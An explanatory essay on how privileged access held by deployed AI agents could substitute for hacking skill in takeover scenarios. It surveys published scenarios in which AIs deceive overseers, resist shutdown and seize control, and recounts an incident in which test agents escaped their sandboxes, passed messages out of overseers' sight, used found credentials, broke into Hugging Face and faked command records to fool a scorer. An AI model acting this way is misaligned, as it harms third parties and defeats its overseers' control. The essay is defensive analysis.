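# Privileged Access Held by Deployed AI Agents as a Substitute for Hacking Ability in Takeover Scenarios

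## Credentials, permissions and what takeover scenarios need an AI to hold

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a cloud interface. Agents need access to other people's computers to do useful work, and companies and governments now give them access to code, cloud accounts and intrusion detection systems. An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. In takeover scenarios, the AI often hacks into a computer system first.

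A company might run its business on rented servers, all managed from one cloud account. An intruder would have to break into that account, perhaps through a software flaw or an employee who opens a malicious attachment, and any attempt could fail or trip an alarm. If the company sets up an agent to manage the same servers and gives it an administrator key on its first day, the agent can create and delete servers, read the data on them and issue new keys. The agent doesn't have to break in, and no alarm goes off, because the company gave it this access.

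Published takeover scenarios have six requirements in common: unsanctioned computing power, copies of the AI's weights, persistence after discovery, the ability to disable or mislead defenders, control of essential systems, and influence over people or force. Which of these could a misaligned AI get through this kind of access, which agents hold legitimately, and which would it still have to get by hacking?

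### Keys and what they unlock

The administrator key is a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is acting and unlocks what that identity may do. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether that identity may do what it requests. When the agent asks the cloud service to delete a database, authentication confirms that the request comes from the company's server-management agent, and authorisation compares the request with the list of actions the company allows that agent. Neither check depends on the reason for the request. A thief with a copy of the key would also pass both checks, which is why intruders so often go after credentials.

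Each entry on the list is a permission, an authorisation to take a specific action, such as reading a file or deleting a server. An affordance is a resource or channel through which an AI system can act, such as internet access or a code runner. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a framework of deployment context, affordances and permissions. It illustrates the difference between affordances and permissions with a social media site. An AI system may be able to reach the site and read posts but lack permission to publish. It may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, so it cannot publish until someone connects it.

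Some permissions allow more than their names suggest. Stix and colleagues point out that an AI system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. A system allowed to run arbitrary code on a machine can do so without its overseer knowing. Security engineers use the term "privileged access" for permissions to change or destroy systems or data that others depend on, or to change who else has access. The key in the example grants all of these permissions.

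Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its task requires, so that an agent whose job is to restart servers cannot delete the backups. Segmentation means dividing systems so that access to one part gives no access to the others. If a company keeps its payroll in a separate account under separate keys, an agent that wrecks the servers still cannot access the payroll. These precautions help against honest mistakes as well as attacks, but an agent with fewer permissions can do fewer tasks.

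How much access a company should give an agent depends on how far it can trust the agent. A misaligned AI is one whose goals or actions depart from what its developers or deployers intended, and testing before deployment can miss this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice. An agent can also do harm without having harmful goals of its own, if an attacker uses prompt injection to exploit its legitimate access. The attacker places text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats that text as instructions. For example, a line in a customer's complaint might tell the agent to send its key to an outside address.

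### The scenarios

The six requirements come from three main texts. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, leaves aside why they would, and explains how they could succeed even with abilities no better than a person's. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose successive models, such as Agent-1 and Agent-2, gradually take over its research. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and their appendix includes all twelve.

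All of this is evidence about what thoughtful people believe an AI would need, but it is weak evidence about what will happen. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even when that story is improbable. The twelve scenarios in the *Playbook* also passed a test of concreteness, but they were not tested for likelihood. One of them, about an email assistant that slowly makes its users anxious about writing to each other, does not help in working out what a takeover requires.

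The list of six comes from asking what the AI in each story depends on when people might have stopped it, and how the AI got it. No single text contains the list. An AI seizes access when it gets past a control that should have kept it out, for instance by exploiting a software flaw or using a stolen credential. It has granted access when someone with the authority to give it that access does so. Stix and colleagues draw much the same distinction when they write of an AI system acquiring access "through humans or independently".

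An awkward middle case is when a person grants access because the AI has deceived, bribed or threatened them. It seems best to count this as access received from people, because repairing software flaws would not prevent it and the logs would show an authorised person approving a request.

### Six requirements, and how the AI meets them

Computing power determines how many copies of an AI can work at once. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training would then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the hardware that trained the system could run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares that to between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. These copies threaten people only if some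 of them run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which researchers call a rogue deployment.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs can get the hardware with or without hacking. Human allies rent servers for them, or they pose as ordinary customers, or they exploit security holes in a company's servers and fake the appearance of normal work. In a scenario by Rohin Shah and colleagues, one of the twelve in the *Playbook*, the AI gets hardware only by hacking into other systems, where it runs illicit copies of itself. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers and survive on its own if it escaped. But Agent-4, the model that does turn against the company, never tries to escape. It runs as 300,000 copies on hardware OpenBrain gave it, and uses that hardware to design a successor. OpenBrain approved the research project but doesn't know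 that Agent-4 is designing the successor to serve Agent-4's own interests.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with those numbers and enough hardware can run the model. If there are copies in several places, closing one data centre doesn't stop the AI. The scenarios rely on hacking most for getting these copies. In Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen's scenario, another of those that Stix and colleagues collect, an AI finds security vulnerabilities, escapes through them and copies itself to data centres around the world. In Karnofsky's scenario of a lone AI in a world with few AIs, the AI also starts by hacking into servers, and human allies then run more copies for it.

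In the one theft of model weights that *AI 2027* describes in detail, Chinese spies use an insider's administrator credentials to get into the servers. They still have to extract encryption keys from the hardware, so the theft combines granted and seized access. They then copy roughly 4 percent of the model from each of about 25 servers, and the whole operation takes less than two hours. Agent-4 steals no weights in the part of the story where it gains its hold on OpenBrain. It relies instead on the successor that the company has asked it to build.

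If people discovered the AIs and tried to switch them off, Karnofsky thinks this would hinder the AIs but not stop them, provided they had somewhere safe from shutdown. Human allies might own such a place on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to notice, or the AIs might break into other people's hardware and hide there.

In a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, organisations across many sectors install an AI to protect them from cyberattack. It comes to treat shutdown attempts as threats and uses the access it was given to revoke the administrators' privileges. When people finally pull systems offline, the AI remains in firmware and backups, and recovery is slow. Agent-4 has to do even less to stay in use. OpenBrain's researchers assemble evidence that it is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of company and government representatives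 then votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese rival is two months behind. The majority considers the evidence inconclusive.

That committee also relies on defenders whom Agent-4 can mislead. OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity, a natural choice given its skill at hacking and the fear of Chinese spies. Weaker models check its code, but it holds back on the research most likely to expose it and gives needlessly confusing explanations when people ask for them. All of its authority here is granted, and it uses deception to avoid being caught. Barnett and Gillen's AI instead seizes control of the data centre where it is being trained and falsifies its performance figures. Karnofsky again allows for both seized and granted access, saying that AIs may exploit security holes to create false appearances and that those already assisting human security staff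 may side with the attackers.

People give AIs control of essential systems more readily than anything else a takeover requires. In a second scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, American utilities hand much of the electricity grid to AI systems that turn out to be optimising for the wrong thing. Blackouts grow longer, and by 2028 some of the AIs block human intervention entirely. In a third, an AI with a role in military coordination misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones. Karnofsky expects companies and armed forces to put AIs in charge of robots, and perhaps of military aircraft, because they benefit from it. He also describes how AIs could infiltrate computers worldwide until they can disable most other people's equipment. The essential system at OpenBrain is the company itself, and Agent-4 largely controls its daily operation by the time the warning signs appear.

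An AI can't easily gain influence over people by hacking alone. Karnofsky's AIs recruit allies through deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment later, and try to coerce political leaders and chief executives. They may already operate military drones, or may gain access to force by striking a deal with a government. Barnett and Gillen's AI manipulates terrorist groups and helps them make biological weapons. The racing version of *AI 2027* ends with the AI releasing such weapons in major cities and hunting down survivors with drones. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that combines hacking with permissions by stealing billions of dollars from financial systems and using the money to bribe people to approve its changes to software.

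The scenarios differ in how many of the six an AI needs. Agent-4 makes considerable progress toward takeover without a copy of itself outside the company. The grid AIs control something essential and resist interference, but they command no force and have no allies, and governments eventually remove them, with heavy losses. Stix and colleagues class eight of the twelve scenarios, including this one, as bounded, meaning that people can eventually contain the damage. The other four end in human extinction.

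An AI therefore has takeover-relevant control when it holds enough of the six requirements, for long enough, that people could not readily take control back. There is no agreed number that counts as enough. How long the AI holds them may matter as much as how many it holds. The company in the opening example can cancel its agent's key in a minute if it knows what the agent is doing and still controls the account, but the agent could undermine both conditions by issuing new keys.

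## Why access already held could stand in for the ability to break in

An intruder has to complete several steps in a row and can fail at any of them. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from scanning the target to taking control of its network, but a simpler list of five is enough here. The intruder gets into part of the network, gains higher privileges, moves to other systems, secures a way to stay or return, and then does what it came to do, such as copying data or deleting servers.

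People who give an agent access do some of this work for it. The server-management agent in the earlier example starts in a position that an outsider could reach only by breaking in, gaining higher privileges and moving between systems.

The agent's advantage in persistence is less clear. Its account works until someone cancels it, but takeover scenarios call for keeping access after discovery, which an intruder may be better able to do. The company knows about the agent's account and how to close it, but it may not know where an intruder has left a back door. The agent could issue itself new keys, but that would normally leave a record.

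Granted access also makes harmful actions harder to notice. Security monitoring relies heavily on spotting unusual activity, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or a program that probes one machine after another. But if an agent has permission to copy a database every night as a backup, a copy it makes for some other reason may not look unusual, and a defender has to work out why the agent made it. It does help the defender that the company knows whose account it is and can review what the account did.

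If these points hold, an AI with access needs less hacking skill to do a given amount of damage. How much less depends on which systems the access covers. Permission to manage one company's servers is little help to an AI that needs to control a power grid, and a careful company may wall off its most valuable systems even from its own administrators. The AI would still have to break in, but from a better starting position.

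### A worked example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an AI has a 0.3 chance of getting through each of the five stages, and that the stages are independent. It completes all five with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24 percent, about once in 400 attempts. If people have already granted it the first three stages, it needs only the last two and succeeds with probability 0.3^2, or 9 percent, about 37 times as often. To do equally well without any access, an AI would have to be skilled enough to have a 0.62 chance at each stage, about double the original 0.3.

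A much better hacker, with a 0.9 chance at each stage, has a 59 percent chance of success without access and an 81 percent chance with it, so access multiplies the chance by only 1.4. In general, if the chance per stage is p and people grant k stages, access multiplies the chance of success by 1/p^k, which approaches 1 as p approaches 1.

| Chance per stage | Success with no stages granted | Success with three stages granted | Ratio | Difference |
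|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 9% | 37 | 9 points |
| 0.7 | 17% | 49% | 2.9 | 32 points |
| 0.9 | 59% | 81% | 1.4 | 22 points |

The ratio falls steadily as skill rises, so access matters less in relative terms. But the difference in percentage points grows until the chance of success per stage is about 0.74, then shrinks. Access therefore adds the most successful attacks when the AI is a decent but unreliable hacker, and it still adds a good many when the chance per stage is 0.9.

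Real stages are not independent, and multiplying their probabilities together exaggerates the value of access whenever success at one stage predicts success at the others. A company that neglects to update its software probably also neglects to separate its systems, so an intruder who gets through one stage there is likely to get through the next. In an extreme case, three companies in ten are so careless that every stage succeeds, and the other seven are so careful that every stage fails. The average chance at each stage is still 0.3, but the AI succeeds 30 percent of the time whether or not people grant it the first three stages, because the remaining stages succeed only at the three careless companies.

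The value of inside access also depends on how many attempts an AI can make. At a 0.24 percent chance of success per attempt, about 285 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. An AI that can fail hundreds of times without consequence can therefore make up for a lack of access by trying repeatedly. Starting with access is worth far more if a single failure alerts the defenders, because the AI can't then rely on repeated attempts.

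### Access given and access taken

Stix and colleagues base their framework on an AI system's surroundings because they think researchers still understand too little about how the system's own capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. They start with the deployment context, meaning what people use the system for and the environment it runs in. A company should ask whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. It should then check that the task needs each affordance, consider everything that affordance makes possible, and apply least privilege. On this view, the same administrator key is much more dangerous at an electricity company than in an account full of test data.

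Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push toward giving AI systems more access in more important places. Unless people manage that pressure well, they think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control, or could get them on their own. Society can reach this state before anything goes wrong. The harm begins with a catalyst, which may be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Bengio and colleagues also group loss of control with malfunctions, separately from malicious use.

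AI systems can come to hold privileged access in two ways. People can hand it over a little at a time because the systems are useful, or a system can acquire it for itself. The two can mix, since a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access.

The definition covers both the access a system holds and the access it could get, so it doesn't settle which matters more. An AI system could put society in a state of vulnerability if it were a good enough hacker with hardly any permissions, or a poor hacker with a great many. The argument is theoretical, and whether granted access makes much difference in practice depends on how well AI systems can now break in without it.

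### How well AI can break in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

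By December AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's paper *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network that had undergone threat modelling and a security design review and had no planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

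A model that succeeds every time has little to gain from granted access, at least on that network. But the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. AISI's ranges have also tended to skip the entry stage. AISI wrote in earlier descriptions that its attack chains begin at the point of initial network access. The result therefore partly measures what a model can do once it has a foothold, and people give an agent a foothold when they give it credentials.

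The record is more mixed on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reported that the model solved 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. One way for a model to reach that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

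These abilities have grown faster than AISI expected. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If this continues, more AI systems will move toward the bottom row of the table, where access raises the chance of success by a smaller factor.

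Attackers outside the laboratory still seem to rely on easier methods. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none of them used new weaknesses. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. AISI has also published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour in its own cyber testing. OpenAI's incident was more serious, and the agents in it used both kinds of access.

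### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, the research organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its staff wrote with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

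The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write a working attack on vulnerable software. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from the internet and the other agents. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of the break-in, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among these.

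OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for an internal store of software packages so they could install the tools they needed. On 12 May, during training, an agent used it to leave a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. The credential already let them write files, so they did this without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI hadn't foreseen that they would write to each other. In July the agents started a new board by putting messages in folder names. METR found that this required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board between 8 and 13 July.

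The agents also found credentials that other people had left exposed on the public internet. In May they found six belonging to Hugging Face users. On 9 July they found one for an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and used the account to store attack files and more credentials. On 10 July an agent found 14 more Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could upload material, and posted the credentials to the board. Nobody had granted the agents this access, so it counts as seized, but getting it took more searching than hacking. The Hugging Face credentials let the agents act as ordinary users of the site.

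For the rest, the agents had to exploit flaws, many of them previously unknown. On 26 June, agents found a flaw in the package store that let them turn their shared credential into an administrator credential. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, but agents used it to reach the internet again on 8 July. The next day, two agents separately took full control of the machines hosting their sandboxes, and one also used further weaknesses in the store to bypass OpenAI's network controls. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose Hugging Face's production credentials, and that afternoon agents began running commands on the company's servers.

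They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They first got in through a flaw, but much of their later progress relied on credentials taken from Hugging Face's own systems, and the permissions attached to those credentials largely determined how far they could go.

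METR counted about 700 agents that joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent took part. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group cheat. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those METR examined, contained faked records of commands, all apparently small trials of ways to fool the scorer.

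METR's evidence on motives is unusually direct because the investigators had the agents' written reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their review concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They did not assess how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the account of that comes from OpenAI alone.

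By that account, OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package store crashed, responders discovered that agents had administrator control of it. The responders then took it offline. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again.

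Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after they first broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI now monitors models' written reasoning with a system that it believes would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Use of granted access does not always look like normal work. On 27 June, the agents' scanning set off an alarm in the monitoring tool. But the agents were part of an authorised test, and they kept running. An outsider caught scanning the same network would probably have been stopped. Legitimate status can protect an agent even after someone has noticed it behaving strangely.

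Agents also broke into OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found materials that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. They then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which would be valuable to an AI trying to disable the defenses against it. This time, responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the first alert.

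OpenAI's first attempt at a repair is a reason for caution about the whole argument that access can substitute for hacking skill. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work and blocked the flaw that had turned it into an administrator credential. Within two days the agents had found another way out. People dispute how much narrowing an agent's access can achieve, but these agents used hacking skill in place of the lost credential, so the substitution can also work in reverse. They still needed something to start from, and a connection to a store of software packages was enough.

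## How agents get their credentials and why they often hold too much

The agents in the OpenAI incident began with one shared credential. Companies' agents hold access in several forms, and the form determines whose name appears in the logs, how long the access lasts and how it is revoked.

The simplest arrangement is to run the agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account. A coding assistant started this way can open any file the employee can. *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that such an agent can impersonate the user, which makes it hard to prove later who did what. The logs record the agent's actions under the employee's name. The agent keeps its access for as long as the account exists, and closing the account locks out the employee too.

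A company can instead give an agent a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. If only one agent uses the account, the logs identify that agent, and an administrator can disable it without disturbing anyone else. But an employee's departure doesn't prompt anyone to close the account, so it keeps working until an administrator disables it. An agent with its own account may also have wider rights than the people it serves. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, points out that an employee who can't open a code repository may be able to get the code by asking the company's agent for it.

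A third option is a delegated token, usually issued through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act in someone's account without their password. The application requests particular permissions, called scopes, such as reading a calendar, and the user or an administrator approves them. The service then issues a token that carries those scopes, and the application sends it with each request.

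The service can record both the application and the user who approved it. Tokens can expire quickly, but the application can often renew them without asking again until someone withdraws the approval. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader kind of permission that Microsoft 365 also offers. A delegated permission limits an application to what the signed-in user can reach, while an "application permission" gives it access across the organisation with no user signed in.

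Many agents use a plain API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. NIST notes that these keys don't prove identity and tend to give access to the whole service. The service's log shows which key was sent with a request but not who sent it. A key often works until someone replaces it, and replacing it interrupts every program that uses it.

An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. Developers leave keys and passwords in configuration files, logs and environment variables, which are settings that a computer passes to the programs it starts. Goel tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in four risky situations, running each one ten times without safeguards. In the one where environment variables held secrets, the agent went beyond its task in all ten runs. The test was very small and designed to bring out the problem,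 but the agent needed no hacking skill.

When an agent uses a secret it has found, its actions appear in the log under the name of the secret's owner. The agent keeps this access for as long as the secret works, even if the company cancels the agent's official credentials. The company let the agent read the file containing the secret but never decided to let it use the secret, so the access is hard to classify as either granted or seized.

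Companies mix these forms. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 online survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit. Respondents could give several answers when asked how an agent's identity typically appears when the agent acts. An application or workload identity was named by 52 percent, a shared service account by 43 percent, a dedicated identity for the agent by 36 percent and a human user's identity by 31 percent.

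Only 32 percent of respondents said they could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. The survey's summary overstates the problem by describing the other 68 percent as unable to distinguish them clearly, since that group would include anyone who could tell them apart fairly well. Still, a misaligned agent that acts under an employee's name would be harder to find.

### Why the excess builds up

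Some of the excess comes from how cloud companies group operations into permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) used tables published by Microsoft and Google to work out which operations each permission allows. Listing someone's Google Analytics accounts takes a single operation, but the narrowest permission that includes it also allows 72 others.

Sometimes no option is clearly the narrowest. An agent that has to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can hold a permission that allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, or one that allows 565, only 61 of which do. Neither set contains the other, so the better choice depends on whether the company worries more about what the agent can see or what it can change. Xu found no single smallest choice for about 30 to 33 percent of Microsoft tasks and 3 percent of Google ones.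 Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these rates describe the available permissions, not how often a working agent runs into the problem.

Letting agents choose their own permissions would help only partly. Xu gave six leading models lists of possible permission grants, each sufficient for the task, and told them to add as little access as possible. In 99 percent of 1,708 decisions, the models avoided grants that consisted of a smaller sufficient grant plus extra access. But in 22 percent, they chose a grant when another on the list was safer on at least one of Xu's four measures of risk and no worse on the others.

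Agents are also useful because people can give them varied work, but this makes it hard to predict what access they will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise the open issues in one code repository. A token for reading that repository is enough, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that this flexibility tempts developers to give agents a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

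The usual alternative is to start an agent with little access and have it ask a person for more. People soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts from the company's coding agent. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. A test with commands known to be dangerous gives better evidence. According to Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 937. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had a reason to make human review look bad, because it published its data to explain why it was replacing the prompts with that classifier.

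Independent studies support this, though. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 people before a usability study, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 80 in which the user had set the agent to run without asking. The prompts can also be uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

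This fatigue adds to an agent's permissions when users click "Always Allow", which turns a single approval into a lasting one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes such choices as silently widening what users trust the agent to do. An employee who clicks "Always Allow" to finish one task may not know months later that the agent still has the permission.

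Standing access is access that remains in place between tasks. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines its opposite, just-in-time access, as access that a system grants when a task needs it and removes when the task ends. With standing access, an agent that has done ten different jobs may hold the permissions for all ten. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 20 percent of respondents said their agents' credentials changed continuously or with each use, 9 percent said the credentials rarely or never changed, and 33 percent didn't know.

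Often nobody is responsible for noticing that an agent no longer needs its access. When Baron asked who was mainly responsible for agents' access, 28 percent of respondents named the security team, 21 percent developers, 19 percent IT and 9 percent the identity management team. Another 9 percent said there was no clear owner. A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 82 percent of enterprises had agents they had not known about, and reported that many agents keep their credentials long after people stop using the agents. Even if an abandoned agent isn't running, any person or program that finds its working credentials can use them.

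### Opinions and measurements

In the January survey, 74 percent of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need (53 percent somewhat, 21 percent strongly). These are opinions, and nobody checked the agents' permissions. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53 percent of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Another vendor, Zenity, commissioned that survey. The respondents know their own systems, so their answers are some evidence, but neither figure shows how much excess access agents have.

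Studies have found large excesses of permissions, mostly in ordinary software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) found that serverless applications, which are cloud programs that run only when called, held 418.75 permissions on average and needed 1.55. One wildcard in a cloud policy can cause such an excess by granting every action on a service. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an earlier study that judged 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub to be over-privileged. Longo and colleagues analysed 1,069 third-party applications for Microsoft 365 and found that many had organisation-wide access that their stated purpose didn't clearly require, such as the right to read and change the entire staff directory.

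The best count so far for agents themselves is in *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026). A search of more than 196,000 GitHub repositories found 9,265 current workflows that use coding agents. Among those that start when a person posts an issue or comment, 85 percent restrict who can trigger the agent, but only 19 percent state what the agent's token may do. The rest rely on the repository's default settings, which may be narrow, so the omission doesn't prove that the agent has too much access.

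None of these studies compares the permissions deployed agents hold with those they use. Agents work on the same cloud platforms as ordinary software, often through the same accounts, so they probably have a lot of access they don't need too. How much of that access would help an AI take control depends on the specific permissions.

### Remedies, and how many organisations use them

The proposed remedies are to give each agent its own identity, issue tokens that expire quickly, limit permissions to the task and name a person responsible for the agent. The standards work is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible NIST project on identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the people they act for and logging what they do. They ask how to apply least privilege when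 nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of them and is still inviting comments (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

Much of the technology already exists. NIST recommends SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities, so an agent can have its own name linked to the person or system operating it. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a secret key held by the rightful program, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program ask for one specific action instead of choosing from a fixed list, which addresses the coarse permissions that Xu measured.

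OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, includes identity and privilege abuse in its list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, which drew on input from more than 100 people. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* traces this abuse to weak scoping, cached credentials and inherited roles. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advise treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly scoped privileges and having a human owner sign off on what each agent can do.

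Per-task permissions would do the most to reduce the access an agent holds at any moment. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations settled for broad roles because they couldn't reissue a person's permissions for every task, but that software can read an agent's written task and work out which permissions it needs. The paper concludes that this approach is feasible and should keep working as agents become more capable, because an agent can't misuse a credential it never received.

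That last claim is too strong, because an agent may find another credential or exploit a flaw, as OpenAI's agents did. NIST gives the same warning about agents with strictly limited authorisation. The software that assigns permissions can also make mistakes, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a manipulated prompt could lead to a request for broader access than the user intended. Per-task permissions still give a misaligned agent less access to start with, and they help more if the company also removes the keys left in its files.

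Few organisations seem to have these controls fully in place. In the January survey, 18 percent of respondents said an agent's access typically depended on the agent's own permissions, while 23 percent said it followed those of the person making the request. Only 22 percent applied their access rules to agents very consistently. If an agent misbehaved, 49 percent could disable its identity, but only 29 percent were very confident they could revoke its access quickly, and 7 percent had no clear way to do so.

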